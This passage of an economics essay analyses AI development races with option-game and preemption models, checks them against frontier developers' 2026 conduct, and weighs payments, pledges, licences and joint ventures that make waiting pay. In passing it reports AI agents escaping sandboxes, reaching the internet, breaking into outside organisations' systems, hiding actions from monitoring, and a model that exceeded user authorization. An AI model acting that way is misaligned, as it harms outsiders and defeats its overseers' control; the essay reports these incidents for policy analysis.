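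Roussel and colleagues also found that a pause is easier to sustain when winning matters less and when nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. They accepted that the conditions for a pause are hard to meet at present but argued that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and government initiatives. In a 2023 YouGov poll, for example, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. This is weak evidence of how a government would weigh that risk against falling behind a rival. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an accompanying essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, they conceded that two states might fail to agree on a pause that suited them both, for lack of trust and verification.

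### Stopping a race that is under way

Tan objected that Abraham and colleagues had modelled the choice to start racing, when the real race had already begun. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) began with two firms that are already racing and asked when they would stop. Drew Fudenberg had also co-written the 1985 model of preemption. Each firm's technology advances steadily until the firm stops for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits for ever. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

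A firm should stop development when the risk of disaster from continuing exceeds the percentage gain in profits. If another month of development would raise all its future profits by 2% but carry a 3% chance of losing them all, the firm should stop, provided that its rival stops too.

If the firms can see each other stop, this rule limits how far any race can go. When two firms are level, no equilibrium takes the technology beyond the first point at which a firm would want to stop if its rival's technology went no further. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too, rather than advance alone. Tan's players cannot influence each other in this way, because one of them deploys the moment the other holds back. Fudenberg and Koh also found a lower limit, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced.

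In one of their examples, a firm's profit is its share of a prize that grows by 30% a year with its own technology, and its share rises as it pulls ahead. When two firms have equal technology, progress raises profit at a rate of 80% a year, and 50 percentage points of that come from taking the rival's share. The risk of disaster starts at a rate of 20% a year and grows by 40% a year. It reaches 80% after about 3.5 years, so the firms stop between 1.9 and about 3.5 years in. If they always split the prize equally, they would stop after one year.

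A disaster could still happen before the firms reach these limits. The chance is about 22% if they stop after one year, 44% after 1.9 years and 78% after 3.5 years. In this model, unlike Tan's, greater danger shortens the race. If the risk started at 40% a year instead of 20%, the upper limit would fall from 3.5 years to 1.7. The chance of disaster by that point would be 63%, lower than the 78% with the less dangerous technology, because the firms would stop much sooner.

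### When firms are slow to notice, or do not trust each other

A firm that stops gains little if its rival doesn't notice, because its technology stands still while the rival takes its customers and prolongs the danger. Fudenberg and Koh model this by having each firm learn of the other's stop only after a random delay. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

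In one example, each firm's progress raises its own profits by 50% a year and lowers its rival's by 25% a year. The discount rate is 10%, and a disaster arrives after one year on average unless both firms stop. If both stop now, each is worth ten years of current profit. If both race until the disaster, each is worth 1.2 years of current profit, and a firm that stops while its rival never does is worth 0.7. A firm that stops first therefore loses little if its rival never follows, and gains far more if its rival stops before the disaster. So racing for ever is an equilibrium only if firms need more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped.

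Faster detection rules out the endless race but creates a smaller problem, a war of attrition. Each firm wants the other to stop first so that it can advance a little further before following, and so both push the technology past the limit that would apply if they saw each other perfectly. The overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay, because a firm gains little by outlasting a rival that will soon find out.

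Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh found three zones of trust, where trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. With low trust, firms race until the disaster in every equilibrium. With medium trust, they may either race or stop at once, because each is willing to stop at an agreed moment but not to stop first. With high trust, a firm would stop first if it thought its rival was likely to keep going, so an endless race between two rational firms becomes unlikely. The next table applies their formulas to the same example.

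| Average time to notice a stop | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | below 6.9% | 6.9% to 30% | above 30% |
| 2 years | below 8.7% | 8.7% to 17% | above 17% |
| 6 months | below 7.9% | none | above 7.9% |
| No delay | below 4.7% | none | above 4.7% |

Improving monitoring can at first make it harder for firms to stop racing, though further improvement makes it easier. Two firms that put the chance of disaster at 8% could stop together if detection took four years. If it took two years, they would race in every equilibrium, because the wait would be short enough for each to prefer to keep going until it had confirmed that the other had stopped. At six months, they just reach the high-trust zone, where a firm is willing to stop first and wait for a response.

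The levels of trust in the table are low only because the technology is so dangerous that even a small chance of stopping the race is worth taking. If the risk of disaster were 55% a year instead of 100%, and detection took two years, a firm would need to put the chance that its rival was rational at more than 44%. High trust also does not prevent a disaster if the rival is the type that never stops. If each firm has an even chance of being rational, at least one never stops in three cases out of four, and a disaster is then certain.

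Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that their results depend heavily on stopping being safe and final. If a technology remains dangerous after development ends, a firm that stops still faces the risk it has created, so it stops only when further progress would increase that risk quickly enough. A severe but constant danger then doesn't stop the race at all. Raising the danger by the same amount at every level of technology even prolongs the race, because firms have less of a future to protect. If firms can restart, they may race beyond the limit because they fear a rival will resume, although the threat to resume could also support an earlier stop.

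### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms control the danger only by deciding when to stop. A developer can also make each step safer by putting more resources into safety, and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies that choice. Each firm divides scarce resources, such as computing power and skilled researchers, between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI's arrival.

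They found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the industry towards speed, which makes AGI more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. In Tan's model, adding players changes little, because the shared loss cancels between any two of them. Fudenberg and Koh's upper limit also extends to more than two firms, as long as all of them can see which firms have stopped. In neither model can firms respond to more competitors by spending less on safety.

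Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identified a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, as Tan's players do in the suicide region. In smaller markets, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the risk that it will be disastrous rises on one side of the cutoff and falls on the other. A limit on computing power would therefore delay AGI in any market but could make it more dangerous in some.

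They concluded that mergers, controls on resources, commitment devices for firms and the entry of a cautious public developer can each improve welfare in some circumstances, but none does so in every market. A public developer, for instance, might reach AGI first with a safer system, but it would also add a competitor and could draw computing power and researchers away from firms that would have used some of them for safety.

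## Checking whether frontier AI developers fit the models

An option game must include a step that a firm cannot take back. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, take several such steps. The theory fits some of these steps much better than others.

### Which step is the investment?

Building data centres costs the most. By October 2025, OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to roughly 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, or about $47 billion a gigawatt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped to lower the cost to about $20 billion a gigawatt over five years. If he succeeds, a developer that could wait would save more than half. A finished data centre keeps some value if research disappoints, because its owner can rent it out or use it to serve existing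 customers.

A developer cannot recover the computing time used in a training run, but can stop the run and continue later. Stopping doesn't undo harm a model has caused. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to reach the internet.

Once developers have trained a model, they can use it in their own research. They can switch off this access at any time, but the code the model has written and any later models it helped to train will remain.

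Public release usually means letting customers use a model that runs on the developer's computers. The developer can withdraw the model, but rivals keep what they learned from it. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, is the one step that nobody can reverse. Liberal.gr's *OpenAI* reported that Altman gave this as his reason for postponing OpenAI's open model in July 2025 to run more safety tests.

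The most expensive step is therefore not the hardest to reverse. In the entry example, the firm cannot recover the 100 it spends, but it risks nothing else. A developer that publishes weights spends almost nothing to do so but gives up all control over what happens next.

### The assumptions side by side

| | Entry example | Frontier developers in 2026 | Effect on the pressure to move first |
|---|---|---|---|
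| Length of a lead | Until demand triples | Weeks for a model, months for a company | Weaker |
| Cost of following | Same as leading | Probably much lower | Weaker |
| Rivals | One, identical | Two close together, others not far behind | Stronger |
| Visibility | Complete | Good for releases, poor for training and internal use | Depends on what rivals expect |
| What waiting teaches | Whether demand will grow | Where systems and safeguards fail | Weaker |
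| Who bears the losses | The firm that invests | Partly outsiders, possibly everyone | Stronger |

### How long leads last

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 tests into one index of AI capabilities. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the top place and held it for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4 had previously led for almost a year. In the entry example, a firm that invests 100 would earn about 1.1 from seven weeks alone in the market at a demand of 8.

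Measuring leads by model makes them look shorter than measuring them by company, because a company's new model can replace its own previous one at the top. Epoch's scores imply that OpenAI held the top place from mid-April to mid-November 2025, and its leading model changed three times in those seven months. Globaia, a website that uses the same index, counts only 12 times that the lead has passed from one company to another since GPT-4.

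The leads are narrow, however. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, seven weeks of progress adds about 2 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led in June 2026, but the uncertainty range around its score is 12 points wide. It was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which is about a week of progress at the same rate.

Leads over open-weight models, which anyone can download, are longer. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these models were four months behind closed models on average. They count an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, and the best models take about seven months to gain that much.

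Even that may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, so Epoch's index cannot include them. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models, many of them open, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months.

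Developers could have good reason to fear each other even if leads are short, because firms that all hurry for fear of falling behind will also overtake each other often. The figures measure how long a lead lasts when every developer is hurrying, and a developer that slowed down alone could fall behind for much longer.

### What following costs

In the entry example, a 25% discount for the follower was enough to end the race. The discount in AI may be much larger. DeepSeek released V4 Pro eight and a half months after OpenAI released GPT-5, and the two models have almost the same score on Epoch's index. Epoch's estimates imply that V4 Pro took about a seventh as much computing to train as GPT-5, though the GPT-5 estimate is speculative.

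Training is only part of what a model costs, and copying explains only some of the saving. Methods improve and chips get cheaper for everyone, so OpenAI could probably also have matched GPT-5 for less by then. Savings that come with time make waiting more valuable, but the second-mover advantage includes only what the follower saves by learning from the leader.

There is good evidence of such learning. OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 showed that models could solve harder problems by reasoning for longer before answering (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. By contrast, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that it took more than a year for an open model to match GPT-4.

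Followers can also train their models on answers from a leader's models, a method called distillation. Arbel and Tokson cited Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

If following were this cheap and followers took half the market, developers should be waiting for each other to go first. In the entry example, if the follower got an 85% discount, each firm would enter at a rate of less than 5% a year when demand is 16. But developers produced 17 new leading models in under two and a half years. Leaders must therefore gain, or expect to gain, something that followers do not take from them.

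Revenue is one candidate. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) cites a source who put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. Many customers evidently pay for the best model even though they could soon download one that is almost as good.

### How many rivals, and how alike?

In June 2026, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level, at about 161 on Epoch's index. The best models from seven other companies, four of them Chinese, scored between 149 and 155. Google came third, about five months behind the leaders at the usual rate of progress.

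In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto expected in September that the other developers would struggle to catch up with the top two. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding ability.

The top two developers have similar revenue as well as similar test scores. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), an Axios report based on unnamed sources, gave a figure for OpenAI close to Anthropic's. In the entry example, a firm needed a 31% cost advantage over its nearest rival to wait as long as a lone firm. Epoch has no estimate of the computing used for most of the recent leading models, so nobody outside the companies can say exactly how their costs compare. But it would be surprising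 if either of the top two had an advantage that large over the other.

### What developers can see and learn

Everyone can see a release, but rivals learn about training mainly from what a developer chooses to announce. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October 2026 after a pause but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A competitor that relied on public statements could have believed for three weeks that training was still paused.

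This delay was twice as long as the pause itself. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can be slow to notice that a rival has stopped, but real developers can also be slow to notice that a rival has restarted.

OpenAI did learn something by waiting. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quoted the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their environments and reached the internet. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. When they reported this in October, they had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

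Developers can also learn from each other's accidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists four companies whose models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026. OpenAI disclosed its case in July, followed by Anthropic, Meta and Google. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs. The similarity between these incidents supports Choi and colleagues' assumption that the risks of competing systems are correlated.

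It is less clear that a short wait can teach developers what matters most, which is how to make superintelligent AI safe. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risks of such AI very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, a developer that uses up its lead by waiting may fix its security but still not know how to make the AI safe.

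### Who bears the losses

The break-ins harmed or endangered outsiders first. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. A developer that doesn't pay for all of this damage has too little reason to wait, even if it has no rivals.

A worse accident might also hurt every competitor, as in the models with a shared loss. The accidents of 2026 provide little evidence of how large that loss would be. They suggest, however, that a developer may expose others to harm before it releases anything, so the first dangerous step could be a test or a training run.

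Precautions have a private cost too. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reported OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing those models use. A firm in the entry example whose total costs rose by 20% would lose about a sixth of its value, while a rival that took no precautions would become worth more than twice as much. Monitoring adds far less than 20% to a developer's total costs, so the real effect is smaller but in the same direction.

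### Is there a race at all?

Arbel and Tokson argued that competition in AI, particularly between the United States and China, is not really a race, because it has no finish line, knowledge leaks to competitors, and few customers are tied to one supplier. A developer that speeds up may only help its rivals follow sooner.

Frontier AI developers can have an incentive to race even without a finish line, as the firms in Fudenberg and Tirole's model do. That incentive depends on how much a temporary lead earns compared with following.

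The argument about leaking knowledge is stronger, because leaks both make a lead less valuable and make following cheaper. Arbel and Tokson conceded that some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, have given their owners leads lasting decades. They attributed these leads to industrial capacity and practical know-how that are hard to copy, whereas AI methods spread through papers, public services and staff who change jobs.

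Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, agreed that open models keep closing the gap within months, but thought this mainly helps other countries. He considered the contest between the United States and China winner-take-all. That is hard to reconcile with gaps that close within months, unless so short a lead can do lasting damage to the other side, in war or through faster research.

Faster research is the main reason to think that a small lead could become decisive. If AI made research ten times faster, a seven-week lead would equal about 19 points on Epoch's index instead of 2. Nineteen points is roughly the whole rise from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. The leader might be able to do a great deal in those seven weeks that its rival could not.

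Even a modest chance that the follower will be shut out for good can restart a race that the follower's discount had ended. In the entry example, neither firm wants to go first when the follower gets a 40% discount. Now suppose there is a 25% chance that the leader pulls so far ahead that the follower can never enter, and that both firms learn whether this has happened as soon as the leader enters. Leading and following are then each worth 20 when demand is 6.4, and the firms race to enter at that level.

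Anthropic's Claude models write more than 80% of the code that the company adds to its systems, Freedom Bunker reported. By Anthropic's own measure, which relies on its models' ratings, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, 2026).

These shares don't measure how much faster research becomes. If AI did 80% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would be at most five times faster. Experiments also need computing time, however quickly someone writes the code. Arbel and Tokson expected diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the eventual limits. They also thought that competitors would catch up once the competitors' own systems began to improve themselves.

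Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also thinks that AI cannot yet build its successor without people but may be able to soon. The case for a decisive lead therefore rests mostly on a forecast. A developer that believes the forecast has a reason to hurry now, whether or not it proves correct.

### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice, for two weeks in August and for 11 days in September. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after the August pause. At the usual rate of progress, 11 days amounts to about 0.4 points on Epoch's index, so OpenAI risked little of its position.

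The pauses show that a leading developer can interrupt training and restart it, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of competition. A company without rivals would also stop if it found that its models could escape, and OpenAI may have been protecting itself from lawsuits and new regulation. Measuring the effect of competition would require knowing how long OpenAI would have waited if it had no close rivals.

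On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems said the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorized, and described a trade-off between staying within those limits and persisting at difficult tasks. As in the upgrade example, OpenAI could keep selling its earlier models, which made it easier to hold this one back. It could also use the model internally, so outsiders cannot tell how much the decision slowed its research.

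Meta also delayed a model. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay while implying that the industry did not need to slow down together. Meta's best model was about 7 points behind the leader in June, so the company had no lead to lose by waiting. The delay shows that a developer can hold back a release without an agreement, but it doesn't show that a developer about to take the lead would do so.

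Anthropic described its own incentives most openly. In February 2026, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The third version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

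This is close to the best strategy in Pawlina and Kort's model, where a firm can wait without being preempted only if it is far enough ahead. But if a significant lead means several months, neither of the top two developers had one over the other in June. A rule that lets only a clear leader pause may never produce a pause when the top developers are level, which is when racing is most likely.

Anthropic nevertheless slowed down in November. It postponed the start of pretraining (the first long stage of training) for its next model from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may help with research on future models.

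Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a field where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is nearly as long as the median model stays at the top of Epoch's index. On trend, the index rises about 1.6 points in six weeks.

A developer with no secure lead was thus willing to give up some of its position. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had often sacrificed revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, though that is the company's account of itself. Other motives are possible. Anthropic had sold shares to the public 11 days earlier and had reason to reassure regulators and customers. It also planned to use the time to protect its models' weights from theft, which would make it more expensive for rivals to follow and make its own lead safer.

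CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Amodei hoped the delay would encourage other developers to act. That would be a step towards joint waiting, but Google had been releasing new models while Anthropic delayed. Amodei also admitted that a leading company speeds up the whole field, which limits how much restraint it can inspire by staying ahead.

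### Which model fits which step

| Step | Closest model | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Building data centres | Several firms that add capacity | Power or chips so scarce that only the first buyers get them |
| Training a model | Firms already racing that can stop | Rivals able to confirm stops and restarts within days |
| Using it for AI research | A preemption race with secret progress | Evidence that the gains fade or soon reach rivals |
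| Releasing it as a service | Upgrades by rivals that respond quickly | Customers who stay with the first supplier for years |
| Releasing its weights | A shared loss that any one firm can cause | Safeguards that users cannot remove |

The models fit data centres best, because data centres are expensive and long-lived and rivals can see them being built. If Grenadier's model of firms that expand gradually applies, competition should shorten the time developers wait before building, but not eliminate it. Developers who build well ahead of demand may be trying to secure scarce electricity and chips, in which case they would be racing for limited supplies rather than expanding gradually.

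The evidence suggests that preemption is weak for public release, because leads are short and rivals learn from whatever the first developer shows. If a better model only moved customers from one developer to another, two developers would pass the test for joint waiting. With nine developers, the other eight would share the loss of customers, so each would have less reason to respond immediately, and a single company that refused to wait could end the joint waiting.

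Internal use fits the race models best, because a developer can gain from it without showing rivals anything they could copy. Leaks that make a public lead nearly worthless reduce the value of an internal lead much less. Release decisions, such as the one on GPT-6.1 Astra, are therefore a poor guide to whether developers are slowing down internal use, where speed might matter most.

The conclusion about internal use would change if AI-assisted research turned out to speed up progress only a little, or if trailing developers with similar tools kept closing the gap at the current rate. Developers could then treat a rival's lead as temporary and wait for more information. If the gap between the best unreleased models widened instead, the short public leads of 2024 to 2026 would no longer be a reason to expect weak preemption.

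## Designing commitments and contracts that make waiting pay

An agreement can delay a race by narrowing the gap in value between leading and following, as Tan's guaranteed share for the follower does, or by making the first move unprofitable, as a large enough liability does. Firms can also use simpler arrangements that don't depend on a disaster.

### Paying the firm that comes second

Suppose the two firms in the entry example agree, before either enters, that whoever enters first will pay the other 12.5. At a demand of 8, leading is then worth 50 − 12.5 and following is worth 25 + 12.5, so both are worth 37.5. At any lower demand, each firm would rather follow. The first entry therefore happens at a demand of 8 instead of 5.33, which is when a firm with no rival would enter.

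| Arrangement | First entry at | Leader's value when demand is 5.33 | Other firm's value when demand is 5.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 5.33 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| One firm gives up the lead | 8 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| The leader pays the other 12.5 | 8 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Joint venture with a single entry | 8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

The payment needn't be exact. A promise of 6 moves the first entry to 6.4 and recovers three quarters of the gain. But a payment above about 16.7 is too large, because neither firm then wants to lead at any level of demand, and each waits for the other.

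Huisman and colleagues object that neither firm would accept second place. Signing early avoids this problem because neither firm has to agree in advance to be second. To ensure that the leader pays after investing, each firm could deposit 12.5 with a third party, which would then give the leader's deposit to the other firm. A firm could still cheat by entering through an affiliate or by claiming that its actions don't count as entry.

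Drug companies have made related payments to makers of generic copies that agreed to delay their entry. The United States Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that such deals can break antitrust law. These deals keep the leader alone in the market for longer, whereas the payment in the example delays the leader and leaves the follower free to enter at 16.

A joint venture goes further by eliminating the second entry. The partners pay 100 once, when demand reaches 8, and share the profits. This adds 5.6 to each firm's value, all of it from avoiding the second entry cost. The example doesn't measure what customers lose by having one fewer competitor in the market.

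In 1993, Boeing and the companies behind Airbus began a joint study of a very large airliner for a market that might not support two. The study ended in 1995, and Airbus later built the A380 without Boeing. A partner in a joint study can cheat by using it to slow the other down while preparing its own product.

### Giving up the lead

When two equal firms are racing, either can end the race on its own by credibly giving up the right to go first. Its rival can then wait until demand reaches 8. At a demand of 5.33, the firm that steps back is worth 11.1, the same as in the race, because racing had already reduced the leader's value to the follower's. Its rival's value doubles, so even a small payment from the rival would leave both better off.

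The result in this example seems to contradict the usual view of one-sided restraint. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that an AI company that pauses while others continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Both can be right, because the result requires two equal firms.

A firm with a lower entry cost than its rival loses value by giving up the lead. If its entry cost is 100 and the rival's is 120, giving up the lead when demand is 4 cuts its value from 14.0 to 6.3. The rival could step back without losing any value, but the lower-cost firm would gain only 0.6, because it could already wait until demand reached 6.92.

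With three firms, a promise by one of them may not delay the first entry and can even bring it forward. Suppose each firm earns a third of Y once all have entered. Without any promise, the first firm enters when Y reaches 6. If one firm promises not to go first, the other two still race and the first entry stays at 6. If it promises to enter last, the first entry moves forward to 5.33. The second firm then has no rival for second place, so it waits until Y reaches 16 instead of 12, and the longer period alone makes going first more attractive.

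Qi (2026) reports in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals kept advancing. He was explaining why Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. The example largely supports him when there are several close rivals. Gan (2026) found in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that when one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow down somewhat.

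Even between two firms, the promise has to hold when keeping it becomes expensive. At a demand of 5.33, a firm gains nothing by breaking it. At 7.9, with the rival still waiting, entering is worth 49 and following is worth 24. The penalty for breaking the promise must therefore be about 25, or the rival will expect the firm to break it and enter early. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop an AI developer, which would take the decision away from the people who are tempted.

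Some contracts push a company to invest sooner. The same paper cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made agreements worth up to $517 billion for computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. If each firm in the example had already committed 40 of its entry cost of 100 and couldn't get it back, only the remaining 60 would count in its decision, and the firms would race to enter at a demand of 3.2 instead of 5.33. A developer that can resell its computing power has more freedom to wait.

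### Pledges that bind only if others sign

A firm that fears being the only one to hold back can make its pledge conditional. It signs now, but the pledge takes effect only when enough rivals have signed, so the firm loses nothing if they refuse.

The hard part is deciding how many firms must sign. With three equal firms, the race ends if two give up the lead. At a demand of 4, the firm that hasn't signed is then worth 5.6, while the two signers are worth 2.8 each, the same as in the race. Each firm would therefore like the other two to sign. Requiring all three to sign and drawing lots for the lead removes this problem, since each firm's expected value is then 3.7, but it also lets any one firm block the agreement.

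Treaties show both sides of this choice. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, adopted in 1997, needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It took effect in 2005 without the United States. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by all 44 countries on a list and has never taken effect.

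A pledge's terms matter as much as the number of firms that sign it. Suppose two firms promise only that neither will enter before demand reaches 8. When it does, both may enter at once, as in a market that opens suddenly, so each can expect no more than the follower's value. At a demand of 5.33, each firm is still worth 11.1. The pledge delays the first entry but doesn't make the firms better off, because the losses from simultaneous entry cancel the gains from waiting. The firms also need to agree on who enters first, by drawing lots or by making the leader pay.

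Qi is more optimistic about plain promises to wait. In that model, two AI developers improve their systems over time, and the first to release gets a larger share of the market. The developers ignore promises that nobody can enforce, but if breaking one is visible and punished, both can wait as long as a lone developer would. They lose little by releasing together in this model because there is no entry cost of 100 for the second developer to duplicate.

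The simplest way to cheat on a conditional pledge is to sign it and leave when complying becomes difficult. Canada announced its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011, when its emissions were far above its target. Secret cheating is worse, because the others may find out too late to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) concludes that restraint between two countries holds only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

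### Licences and patent pools

If whoever leads must license its technology to the follower, the follower pays less to enter. This narrows the gap between leading and following, much like the follower's discount that ended the race at 25%. The firms can also set the size of the discount through the licence fee.

Suppose the leader's know-how would cut the follower's entry cost from 100 to 50, and the follower pays the fee when it enters.

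| Licence fee | First entry at | Second entry at | Each firm's value when demand is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at random, from 16 | at once | 6.3 |
| 18.3 | 8 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 30 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 7.8 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 16 | 6.3 |

Free licences are too generous here, because each firm waits for the other to do the expensive work. A fee of 50 transfers the follower's whole saving to the leader, so the firms race even earlier than they would with no licence. An obligation to license therefore does little to slow a race unless it also limits the price.

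In a patent pool, several owners license their patents to one another on common terms. The American government pressed aircraft makers to form one in 1917, after disputes over the Wright and Curtiss patents had held up production. Members could use the pooled patents for a fixed fee per aircraft. Congress wanted more aircraft, and a pool can speed up an industry by ending lawsuits, even if it also makes being first less valuable.

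A member can cheat by licensing its patents while withholding the practical knowledge that makes them useful. In AI, where much of what a leader knows is unpatented, this would be easy.

Gan considered the extreme case, in which every AI laboratory immediately publishes its findings on how to make models more capable. No laboratory can then get ahead, and each one's research moves all of them closer to danger. Each therefore takes account of the whole risk its research adds, and they slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months at the joint pace.

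Gan acknowledged that real publication comes late, leaves out private research and helps foreign rivals. A company that publishes alone may make things worse. Qi argued that when a trailing company releases its model openly, the leader hurries to earn what it can before customers have a free alternative. That argument is only a sketch, but it concerns one company's decision, whereas Gan's result holds only if every laboratory shares everything.

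### Shared oil fields

When several companies own land above one oil reservoir, each can drain oil from under its neighbours, so each drills too many wells too soon. Under unitization, the owners appoint one operator for the whole field and divide the output by fixed shares, regardless of whose land it comes from, so no owner gains by pumping first.

The owners have to agree on the shares, and an even split can fail. In the example, with entry costs of 100 and 120 and demand at 4, the low-cost firm is worth 14.0 in a race and its rival 5.2. A single project run by the low-cost firm is worth 25, more than the two firms combined in a race. But the low-cost firm would refuse an even split because it would get only 12.5. Any share between 56% and 79% for the low-cost firm would leave both better off. However, both have to agree on who is ahead, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own position.

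Owners can reduce this problem by agreeing early, before they know whose part of the field is best. The owners of Prudhoe Bay in Alaska formed a unit in 1977, before production began. But they held different shares of the oil and the gas, and they disagreed for years over how to use the gas. An owner in that position can favour its own interests without openly breaking the agreement.

Most oil-producing American states, though not Texas, let a large majority of owners legally force the rest to join a unit. This solves the problem of the conditional pledge, because one owner can no longer profit by refusing to sign. But it requires a government with authority over every owner in the field, and no government has that authority over AI developers in different countries.

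### Joining a rival that is ahead

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

The most important missing detail is what the helper receives. Suppose both firms in the entry example promise to help whichever enters first, and the helper gets nothing. Leading is then worth much more than following, so they race until one enters at 4, where the leader gains nothing too. If only one firm makes the promise, it must lead or get nothing. It would be willing to enter at about 4.7, so its rival enters just before that. In both cases, the promise makes the first entry happen earlier.

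Suppose the leader pays the whole entry cost and the helper gets a quarter of the profits. At a demand of 8, leading and helping are each worth 50, so the first firm enters at that level and each firm does as well as it would in a joint venture. A promise to assist can therefore stop a race or start one earlier, depending on a term that OpenAI left unspecified.

A developer that cared only about safe AGI, not who built it, would need no compensation. The charter says that OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others succeed, but investors who have paid for a share of OpenAI's profits are unlikely to agree.

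OpenAI could avoid the commitment without openly breaking it, by deciding that a rival does not share its values or has less than an even chance of success. Because OpenAI alone interprets the promise, it gives a rival little reason to slow down.

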